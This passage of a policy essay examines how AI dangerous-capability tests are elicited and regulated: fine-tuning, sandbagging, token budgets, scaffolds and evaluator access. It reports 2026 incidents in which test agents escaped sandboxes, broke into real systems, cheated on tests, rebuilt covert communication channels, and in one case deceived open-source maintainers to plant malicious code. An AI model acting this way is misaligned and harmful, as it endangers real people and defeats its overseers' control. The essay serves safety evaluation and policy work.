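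OpenAI's conclusion has some weaknesses. The comparison with o3 depends on the company's judgment that o3 was below High. The testers used simple software tools and fairly small sets of training data, and they warn that they may not have drawn out everything the model could do. An attacker might also gain more by training the model on the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The other open-weight models received no comparable training, so the table probably makes gpt-oss look stronger relative to them than it was. Correcting for that bias would slightly strengthen OpenAI's case for release.

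OpenAI couldn't take gpt-oss back once it was released, so it gave more weight than usual to how much the model would add to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level, just as the baseline for judging jailbreaks can rise. They recommend considering absolute risk too, and they expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability.

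### Why companies rarely do it

Evaluators have wanted to fine-tune the models they test for years. The outside evaluators of GPT-4 couldn't do so at the time. Instead, according to Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, they looked for mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove, corrected them by hand and checked whether the model could then finish the task. This was a reasonable substitute, but it depended on their guessing correctly what fine-tuning would fix.

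Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate what their models can do because they don't test versions trained for dangerous tasks. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and that there was little evidence it had followed through. The gpt-oss study is evidence that OpenAI did so for an open-weight model. OpenAI's framework doesn't require fine-tuning for models that stay on the company's servers, and neither Microsoft's framework nor the EU Code requires it.

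A commenter on Adler's post recalled working on some of the first plans for dangerous-capability tests, in 2022. The commenter warned colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning, and they agreed that fine-tuning would be added eventually. Almost three years later, it was still not the norm. The warning seems too strong, since a high score without fine-tuning is still informative and only a low one is likely to mislead.

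Cost is one reason companies hold back from fine-tuning before testing. One helpful-only model can serve for every test, but task-specific training needs new data and a new version of the model for each danger, and perhaps for each major release. Matching the attacker OpenAI assumes could cost millions of dollars in computing alone. However, the sandbagging experiments used very little data, sometimes a single demonstration. A company could do that much for most tests with clear answers, and reserve the expensive training for models whose weights it plans to publish. Training on a few demonstrations would be harder for open-ended tasks such as research, where even experts may be unable to write a good one.

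Companies may already have done some of the training. One participant in the discussion of Adler's post noted that companies sometimes have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to run safety tests on those either. Testing such a version would cost far less than creating one.

Another objection is that the training creates the model people are worried about. A version that never refuses and has practised cyberattacks would be more useful to a thief than the product, so testing requires strong laboratory security. OpenAI kept its trained versions private and described its methods only in outline. The danger is smaller in some fields. In OpenAI's cyber test, the trained version was hardly more capable than the original. If testers only want to remove sandbagging, they could also try adjusting the model's internal signals, which leaves no new weights to steal.

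The most serious objection is that attackers can't fine-tune a closed model, so a fine-tuned score measures something they can't obtain. This is largely true if customers can only send the model prompts, but many companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research that used such a service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and argues that rules aimed only at open weights don't fix the underlying weakness.

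A company that lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service can inspect their training data, limit how much training they do, test the resulting models and shut the service down. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Testers of a hosted model should therefore imitate what a customer could do within the service's limits. They need to imitate an attacker with unlimited access only if they consider theft of the weights realistic.

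Keeping a model's weights private doesn't contain all of its ability either. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open-source model with a frontier model's safeguarded answers could close about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open-source model and an unrestricted frontier model.

The objection also doesn't address sandbagging, which can mislead testers even if no attacker ever trains the model. A closed model that hides an ability during tests might still use it for a customer, or on its own initiative, after deployment. Training the model on a few demonstrations of the tested task takes little effort and helps guard against this, so it is worth doing for hosted models too.

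## How much scaffolding, tooling and computing power to allow

Whether testers use the guarded product, a jailbroken one, a helpful-only version or a fine-tuned one, they still have to decide which tools the model can use, what scaffolding it runs in, how many attempts it gets and how much computing power it can spend on each. In the invented example, better scaffolding and more computing power raise the helpful-only version's score from 45% to 58%, which takes it over the threshold. People who would test the product with its safeguards on face the same decision, because an attacker who finds a jailbreak can run the model inside a good agent for as long as they can pay for it.

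The concern goes back to 2023 work on post-training enhancements, which are improvements such as better prompts and scaffolding that people add after a model is trained. More recent measurements show that these enhancements help a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is

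1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one try fails, and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k tries fail. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 tries (1 − 0.95¹²) and needs 45 tries to reach 90%. Two honest testers could therefore report 5% and 46% for the same model if one allowed a single try and the other allowed 12.

The formula applies to a single task, but a benchmark score is an average over many, so the result of 12 tries depends on how the model's successes are spread across the tasks.

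| How a 5% average arises | Share of tasks solved within 12 tries |
|---|---|
| A 5% chance on every task | 46% |
| A 10% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 36% |
| Certain success on one task in 20, none on the rest | 5% |

Putting the average score into the formula gives the highest possible figure, shown in the top row. To find out what 12 tries would achieve, testers have to run them or at least estimate p separately for each task.

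Tries also stop being independent if a model keeps making the same mistake. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let models submit up to 999 answers per run. On three of their five main benchmarks, when models weren't told whether an answer was right, between 92% and 100% of runs ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer. Feedback makes extra tries more useful, because a model can learn from its failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting answers added 25 points when models were told whether each one was correct and 9 points when they weren't.

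Allowing many attempts is more realistic in cyber tests than in most biology tests. Extra attempts help an attacker who can check whether an exploit works, but a novice with a dozen different protocols for growing a virus can't easily tell which is right. McFadyen and colleagues found that models on a medical benchmark often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so counting only the best answer overstated their performance.

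### What larger token budgets reveal

A token is a word or part of a word, and a token budget limits how many a model can read and write during one run. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes AISI tests that let models use up to 50 million tokens on each of its private cyber tasks. The security company Irregular ran similar tests with up to 1,000 steps. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

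This extra ability was cheap. At the 50-million limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. To judge whether an attack is affordable, Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and the model succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker can expect to pay about $200 per success.

AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the leading models on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a limit on tokens also limits the length of attack that testers can observe. An expert would need an estimated 20 hours for the institute's 32-step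 simulated corporate attack, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The gains outside cybersecurity are uneven. McFadyen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five other benchmarks, with ten runs per task, and compared the usual budgets with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
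| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already use large token budgets for them. AISI puts those gains at about 25% when the starting budget is 1 million tokens. On HealthBench, more tokens barely helped even though the usual budget is tiny.

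A larger token budget doesn't always help on cyber tasks either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on the Cybench puzzles, probably because the model wasted tokens. That fits AISI's finding that older models gain less from larger budgets than newer ones do. But on AISI's own suite of 71 cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A budget that was ample for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

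*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, which tests attack skills, rose with spending, but results on a test of defensive security work did not meaningfully improve. One benchmark on each side is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, testers who keep budgets low will underestimate attackers more than defenders.

Testers also have to decide how to divide a token budget between runs, so an instruction such as "ten million tokens per task" is incomplete. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that models solved 61% of the questions with ten short runs and 42% with one long run, using the same total number of tokens. The advantage of short runs was under 3 percentage points on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did better with one long run.

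Testers looking for a model's best score have to try several settings, because the maximum settings don't always produce it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card originally reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "max" effort. Two days later the company corrected this to "high", a lower setting. Google DeepMind similarly found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on cyber tasks in its deeper reasoning mode.

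### How much the scaffold matters

Commercial coding agents may get more out of a model than a tester's own software does, because developers have put a great deal of work into them. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this for two models. One of METR's own scaffolds, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other, Triframe, has the model suggest and rate several actions for each step, then carries out only the highest-rated one.

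Neither Anthropic's Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. METR resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

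The products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. METR thinks small changes, such as prompts not to give up early, could have moderately improved the results.

Other comparisons found larger differences. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For any one model, success rates differed by at most 8 points, but token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

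That last result may explain some of the disagreement. A wasteful scaffold can score nearly as well as an efficient one if the token limit is high, but it runs out of tokens if the limit is low. Suppose one scaffold needs 1 million tokens for a task and another needs 40 million. Both succeed under a limit of 50 million, but only the efficient one succeeds under a limit of 10 million. The choice of scaffold would therefore matter much more if regulators set a low limit.

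Naming one scaffold for everyone also wouldn't treat all developers equally. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a scaffold that greatly helps some models can hinder others. METR's preliminary results are consistent with this, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

### Three places to stop

Testers could always add another tool or another million tokens, so a rule needs a stopping point. That point could be the setup that customers can buy, the resources of a specified attacker, or the best setup that anyone can build at the time.

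| Where testers stop | Can someone else repeat the test? | What makes the result out of date? |
|---|---|---|
| The setup sold to customers | Yes, while that version is on sale | Any significant product update |
| The resources of a named attacker | Yes, if the rule states a budget and a level of skill | Cheaper tokens and better public tools |
| The best anyone can build now | Only with comparable experts | Any better scaffold or method, from anyone |

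The customer's setup is the easiest to justify, because people will use it and the developer always knows when it changes. But Epoch AI warns that testing with leading products makes results harder to reproduce. Even the way testers connect to a model can affect the results. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one agent benchmark between its own interface and a widely used standard one. The product also doesn't determine a token budget, since customers can usually use as many tokens as they like. And a serious attacker may build a better setup than the product.

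If a rule specifies the attacker, testers can base their budget on what that attacker could spend. METR's template for a safety framework gives, as an example of unacceptable cyber risk, a model that can carry out attacks as sophisticated as a state's for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. A tester could estimate that cost and stop after spending that amount. Such budgets could be far larger than those in current tests. The attacker in the EU Code's security rules can spend up to €1 million on one operation. At $10 a run, even $1 million would pay for 100,000 runs.

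A rule that defines an attacker by budget would also have to state the attacker's skill, perhaps as a number of engineers and weeks, because a skilled team will build a better scaffold than a novice with the same money. The rule's text could stay the same for years, but test results would need updating as token prices fell and the same budget bought more attempts.

Testing a model with the best setup anyone can build comes closest to measuring its full ability, and OpenAI's promise to use the best available scaffolds is an example of this standard. It is the hardest standard to check, because two expert teams will build different setups and neither can show that no better one exists. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that others could repeat, and accepted that more elaborate ones might raise the scores.

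Testers could instead stop raising the token limit when doing so no longer improves the score. McFadyen and colleagues treated a score as nearly flat once it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI is working on a similar idea, a "minimum informative budget" for each test. This stopping rule would work for HealthBench, but not yet for the cyber tasks on which every model was still improving at the limit. A score may also level off only because the scaffold is poor.

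The named attacker seems the best basis for a rule with legal consequences, because two laboratories can easily check whether each spent $100,000 but could argue indefinitely about which scaffold is best. The customer's setup should still be a minimum, as it is in the EU Code, because the rule might otherwise describe an attacker with less help than an ordinary subscriber has.

### Ability found after release

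However much scaffolding, tooling and computing power testers use, someone may later get the model to do more. Developers and regulators can prepare for this by adding a safety margin, forecasting later gains, re-testing regularly, or treating every result as a lower bound.

A safety margin is easier to choose if regulators can convert it into computing power. Suppose each doubling of the token budget adds 2.5 points in the invented example. The helpful-only model with basic tools scores 45%, so it would reach the 50% threshold with four times the budget. A margin of 5 points covers those two doublings. If token prices halved every year, an attacker with a fixed sum of money would use up the margin in two years, even without a better scaffold. If a newer model gained 5 points per doubling, the same margin would last one year.

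A fixed margin gives developers the most certainty, because they know in advance that 45% is the real limit. But some models that would never have crossed the threshold will need safeguards or have to wait for release. The European Commission's Code requires a margin but doesn't specify its size, so developers can't be sure that the AI Office will accept the one they choose.

Forecasts take little effort to make, but they go out of date quickly. Under the Code, companies should estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than that trend. AISI based these figures on 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million, it found a trend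 about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

A forecast can still save work. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could therefore ask mainly whether it fitted the trend, and concluded that it did. METR estimated that the model succeeded half the time on tasks 162 minutes long, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. With a range that wide, a developer whose duties depended on staying on trend could have trouble proving that it had.

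Re-testing a model on a schedule replaces predictions of its capabilities with measurements. According to the extracts in METR's survey, Anthropic's former six-month trigger used calendar time because the company could not measure improvements in elicitation more precisely.

The EU Code uses the same interval. According to the *Safety & Security Chapter* in Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code, signatories must send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. A company could stretch the exception for unchanged models by arguing that the weights are the same. But other parts of the Code require an earlier update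 if new tools, more computing power or better testing methods seriously undermine the case for accepting the risk.

OpenAI and Amazon reassess a model when they make certain changes themselves, such as releasing a major update or allowing customers to fine-tune it. This avoids retesting an unchanged product, but it can miss a better scaffold built by someone else. It works better to retest after anyone makes a significant change, and after six months even if no one has.

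Re-testing mainly takes staff time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so running each one twice a year would take about eight working weeks. Developers also lose some certainty, because a model that was under the threshold in March could be over it in September with the same weights. Customers who have built products on the model would want to know that in advance.

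Treating every test result as a lower bound on a model's capability requires no extra testing and is the most accurate description of what a test can show. On its own, however, this approach would give developers no way to clear even a weak model, because a high score can prove that a model is over the threshold but no score can prove that it is under.

A law could limit that problem by giving each result an expiry date. A developer that tested with the required budget and stayed below the threshold, even with the margin added, could rely on the result for six months. The regulator could reopen the question sooner only if someone demonstrated a materially higher score at a cost the named attacker could afford. The developer would still face some risk of an early recall, but it would know what kind of evidence could cause one.

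## Who may test which version, and the risks of testing without safeguards

A law can call for tests of a helpful-only model with strong scaffolding, but outside evaluators can run them only if they have access to that version. The developer of a hosted model normally decides who can use each version. Evaluators with an ordinary customer account can look for jailbreaks, but if they don't find one, they will learn little about what the model can do without safeguards.

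The table shows the main levels of access and the highest score that each would allow in the invented example.

| Access | What evaluators can test | Highest score (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The guarded model, and any jailbreaks they find | 30% |
| Product with its filters off | Ability that the trained refusals don't hide | Up to 58%, depending on how often the model refuses |
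| Helpful-only model | Ability with almost no refusals | 58% |
| Permission to fine-tune | Hidden ability, and ability an attacker could add | 66% |
| Weights | Ability under any training or scaffolding, on tasks the developer never sees | 66%, or more with better methods |

Evaluators who have only a model's weights can measure its ability but not how well the product is guarded, because the weights don't include the developer's filters or account checks. A regulator who needs to know both has to ask for access to the product as well.

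Evaluators also need time. A team that has a helpful-only model for two days may draw out less ability than one that spends a month on a more restricted version.

### What evaluators have received

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had unusually open access to some leading models. As a trusted testing partner, it can switch off the developers' cyber filters, as it did for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It later tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the same way on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Both broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute cautions that these results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

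Gaps in access limited two of the GPT-5.5 tests described earlier. AISI could not check OpenAI's final safeguards. SecureBio had the model with its content filter off but not a helpful-only version, so it lost many of its protein-design runs to refusals.

Outsiders know much less about CAISI, the US government's testing body. Its evaluations are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how long it had to test Fable 5's safeguards in June or what it couldn't check.

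Evaluators can also ask for records of earlier tests. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic might never have found it if METR had not planned to look at the transcripts.

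### The dispute over access

None of this access is guaranteed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

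The complaint dates back to at least May 2024, when a committee of British MPs asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access before release and to report their reasons. The committee regarded such refusals as breaking an agreement from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, according to Wired-Gov.

Evaluators argue that restricted access makes a model look less capable than it is, and that nobody can tell by how much without testing a less restricted version. A developer that controls access can also choose the version that produces the most favorable result for it. This need not be in bad faith, since a busy company will tend to offer the version that takes the least work to prepare.

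One reasonable argument developers have for limiting access is that tests without safeguards describe a version that nobody can buy. AISI accepts this about its own cyber results, and a headline about what "GPT-6 Astra" did could easily mislead a customer whose version would have refused. But this is a reason to label the results clearly, not to withhold access.

The security argument is strongest for the weights, because every organisation that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. A regulator that asks for the weights ought therefore to meet the security standard that the EU Code sets for developers. Helpful-only access is easier to provide safely, because evaluators can use the model on the developer's servers without holding a copy.

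Testing can also expose trade secrets, since evaluators who can fine-tune a model or read its full reasoning may learn something about how the company built it. CSIS suggests that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for an audit, but nothing that would enable misuse or put intellectual property at risk. Confidentiality agreements can protect most of this information, although a company could also use them to hide a bad result.

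Testing also takes time that developers may not want to give. Anthropic released new versions of its strongest model in June, September and November 2026, so a four-week outside test before each release would take up a good part of the time between releases. Much of that testing could run alongside the company's own. The delay is hardest to avoid when a developer changes the model late, because evaluators must then either test an outdated version or start again.

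### A cyber test that reached real people

The institute's own experience in July 2026 gave developers another argument. To compare two simulated networks, the institute ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents open internet access, because the agents needed to download tools and a capable human attacker would have the same access.

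An agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people files and messages, some with harmful payloads, to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run its code. One agent left public notes on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

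The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

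The behaviour began on July 25. On July 28 the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of the alert, but they had no dedicated monitoring of the test itself, which might have caught the agent days earlier.

Switching off the filters probably contributed to the incident. Fable's filters had flagged nearly every run on one of Anthropic's own hacking tests, so similar filters might well have interrupted the agent. The institute turned the filters off because they would also have interrupted the measurement.

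Giving the agents open internet access seems to have been the more avoidable mistake, since an agent without it could not have contacted a maintainer. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope. The error doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

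### Similar incidents at companies

Developers can't treat this as a problem peculiar to outside evaluators, because their own tests have gone wrong in similar ways.

| Who ran the test | How agents reached outside systems | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Staff had allowed internet access | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive real people |
| OpenAI | The models broke out of an isolated environment | Broke into Hugging Face and took information that helped them cheat on the test |
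| Irregular, testing OpenAI models | A configuration error left the internet open | Broke into a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target |
| Anthropic | The models had internet access in some cyber evaluations | Gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents |

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, a week before the institute discovered its own. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out, gained higher privileges and moved across several systems. CSIS also cites a timeline in which models in training had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. After this activity caused an outage, OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents had rebuilt their communication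 channel, which they later used while breaking into Hugging Face.

In the incident at Irregular, the security company, the model needed no such skill. It appeared to exploit a basic flaw, and it apparently mistook the real website for part of the simulation, according to OpenAI. It also found and used login details for the site. Irregular paused the evaluations while it fixed the problem.

The UK's AI minister told Parliament in September that, in the incidents companies and the institute reported over the summer, operators had set the agent a task and then left it to work for hours or days with little further involvement (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). An evaluator who allows a model that much time to avoid underestimating it also gives it more time to do something unexpected.

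### The pause and the new controls

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and searched its records for similar behaviour it might have missed. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The institute resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after making three changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in these cyber tests. They also plan for the possibility that a capable model will try to go beyond its task, and check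 that the intended solution works.

Australia's government has since published guidance on running such tests. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) covers cases where testers reduce or disable a model's safeguards to see the full extent of its cyber abilities. It recommends limited permissions, login details that expire quickly, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain the model.

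Tighter controls could bring back some under-elicitation. A human attacker can download tools and look up manuals, so an agent tested without internet access may score lower than one a criminal would run. Testers can reduce this gap by providing local copies of common tools and websites, though they can't copy everything. The Zero Energy results show that the institute can still find serious capabilities under its new rules, and it still switches off the filters when it needs to.

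### Does the EU's research exemption cover these tests?

Some lawyers say the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests behind the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. But under Article 2(8), the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, though its developer never meant to test it there. The Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so the developers could argue that an escape from a simulation doesn't count.

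Under a broad exemption, a developer would oddly have fewer duties when running its least guarded version than when selling the guarded one. With no exemption, developers might test prototypes less often or less thoroughly to avoid legal trouble. A sensible middle course would be to exempt tests that stay inside a contained environment and apply the Act once an agent affects anyone outside. The Commission would then regulate the quality of the containment, and developers could still remove safeguards to measure a model.

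### Who should choose the version

A UK parliamentary committee wants the country to rely less on companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. It notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable.

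If a legal right of access didn't specify which version it covered, a company could comply by offering the public product. The UK would also have limited leverage because, as the committee acknowledges, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then release it there late or not at all.

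After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic voluntarily promised designated US agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to supply computing power for testing and have its staff work alongside the government's evaluators. This would let officials measure a model and its safeguards separately, and the staff's help should improve elicitation. But Anthropic hasn't specified whether the agencies would get a helpful-only version, and the promise doesn't cover other governments. Evaluators who depend on a company's engineers and computers may also find it harder to run tests the company doesn't want.

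Another proposal is to place independent evaluators inside the companies. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised this possibility on November 30 in a set of principles for AI safety, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Hungary has suggested doing the same with EU safety teams. Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators a few days after it had withheld pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. Embedded evaluators could see which versions exist before deciding which to ask for, which outsiders can't easily do.

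Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access isn't enough, because developers make many judgments that look like technical details. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model solves 45 tasks out of 100, fails 45 and refuses 10. It scores 45% if refusals count as failures, 50% if testers leave them out (45 of 90), and 55% if they count as successes. Only the first method puts the model below a 50% threshold. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but nothing required the company to present it as a choice.

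Martino Lena therefore wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments, and to require them to explain their choice at each point. Developers could still choose as they liked, but the Office could compare their choices and question the outliers. The Code already requires signatories to explain to the Office how they elicited a model's abilities. With the list, they would no longer decide which of their choices need explaining, although the Office would need enough skilled staff to make use of the explanations.

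The regulator should probably decide which versions to test, since it has to act on the results. Evaluators should choose the tasks and tools, because a developer that knew them in advance could prepare the model for them. The developer should be able to object that a test is unsafe, but it should have to explain why in writing and propose a safer way to measure the same ability. Given the events of July 2026, some of those objections will be justified.

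Any agreement on access also has to settle who can publish the results. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect real secrets, but readers can't tell which. Evaluators could at least be free to publish which version they tested, how long they had and what they couldn't check, since none of that would help an attacker much.

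## Using different states for different regulatory actions

A government can use different versions of a model for different regulatory actions. It may want early notice of a model, stronger protection for its weights, a say over its release, or the power to take it off the market. Each of these actions depends on a different fact. For example, the need to protect the weights depends on what a thief could do with them, while the need for a recall depends on what people can get the product to do now. Much of the disagreement about elicitation states disappears if each state counts only for the actions it is relevant to.

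### Why both scores are useful

Bowen and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2025. They want companies to report both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. If each result is either good or bad, there are four combinations.

| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Response to dangerous requests with safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reliably refuses | Probably safe to host or to publish as open weights |
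| Low | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| High | Reliably refuses | May be safe to host with restrictions; no open weights; customer fine-tuning only with highly reliable safeguards; strong protection against theft |
| High | Often complies | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

A regulator can't tell whether a model's weights are safe to publish just from knowing that the model refuses dangerous requests, or whether the hosted product is fit for sale just from knowing that the model has dangerous abilities.

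Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models, using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate ability and 39 open-ended dangerous ones to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the others with 10–15%. Even with both scores, regulators would still have to choose a threshold for dangerous ability. If it is 60% accuracy, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, o1 might have been safe to host, and the other two might have been safe even as open weights. If it is 80%, none of the four was dangerous, and GPT-4o's compliance was only a warning about its successors.

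The trial used only 39 questions, so a compliance rate of 10–15% means four to six answers. The researchers had no unguarded versions to test, and they made their requests directly, so the trial provides little evidence about jailbreaks. They also recommend a separate test of how easily attackers can get round the safeguards, so their proposal in effect requires three results.

In the review by Bowen and colleagues, few companies reported results for even two versions of a model. OpenAI compared o1 with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported only on versions with few refusals, and Google only on the guarded product. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that didn't identify the version. Alibaba reported a brief test of refusals, and DeepSeek's V3 report had no safety evaluation at all. Outside evaluators mostly tested guarded models. Practice has improved since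 then. Meta rated Muse Spark with and without safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested some models with their filters off.

One objection is that a developer can stop testing once it has convincingly shown either that its model lacks the ability to do harm or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help people prepare for worse cases and for later models. That is a good reply for a capable model, whose refusals won't protect anyone if its weights are stolen. For a clearly weak model, further testing mostly helps the developer plan, and a law could reasonably leave it out.

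### The two-stage rule

The two-stage rule gives each score a legal role. Ability measured without safeguards creates a duty to protect the public, and the tested strength of the safeguards decides whether the developer has met it. In symbols, the duty arises if

s(M, u) + m ≥ T

and the developer has met it if

s(M, g) + n ≤ A

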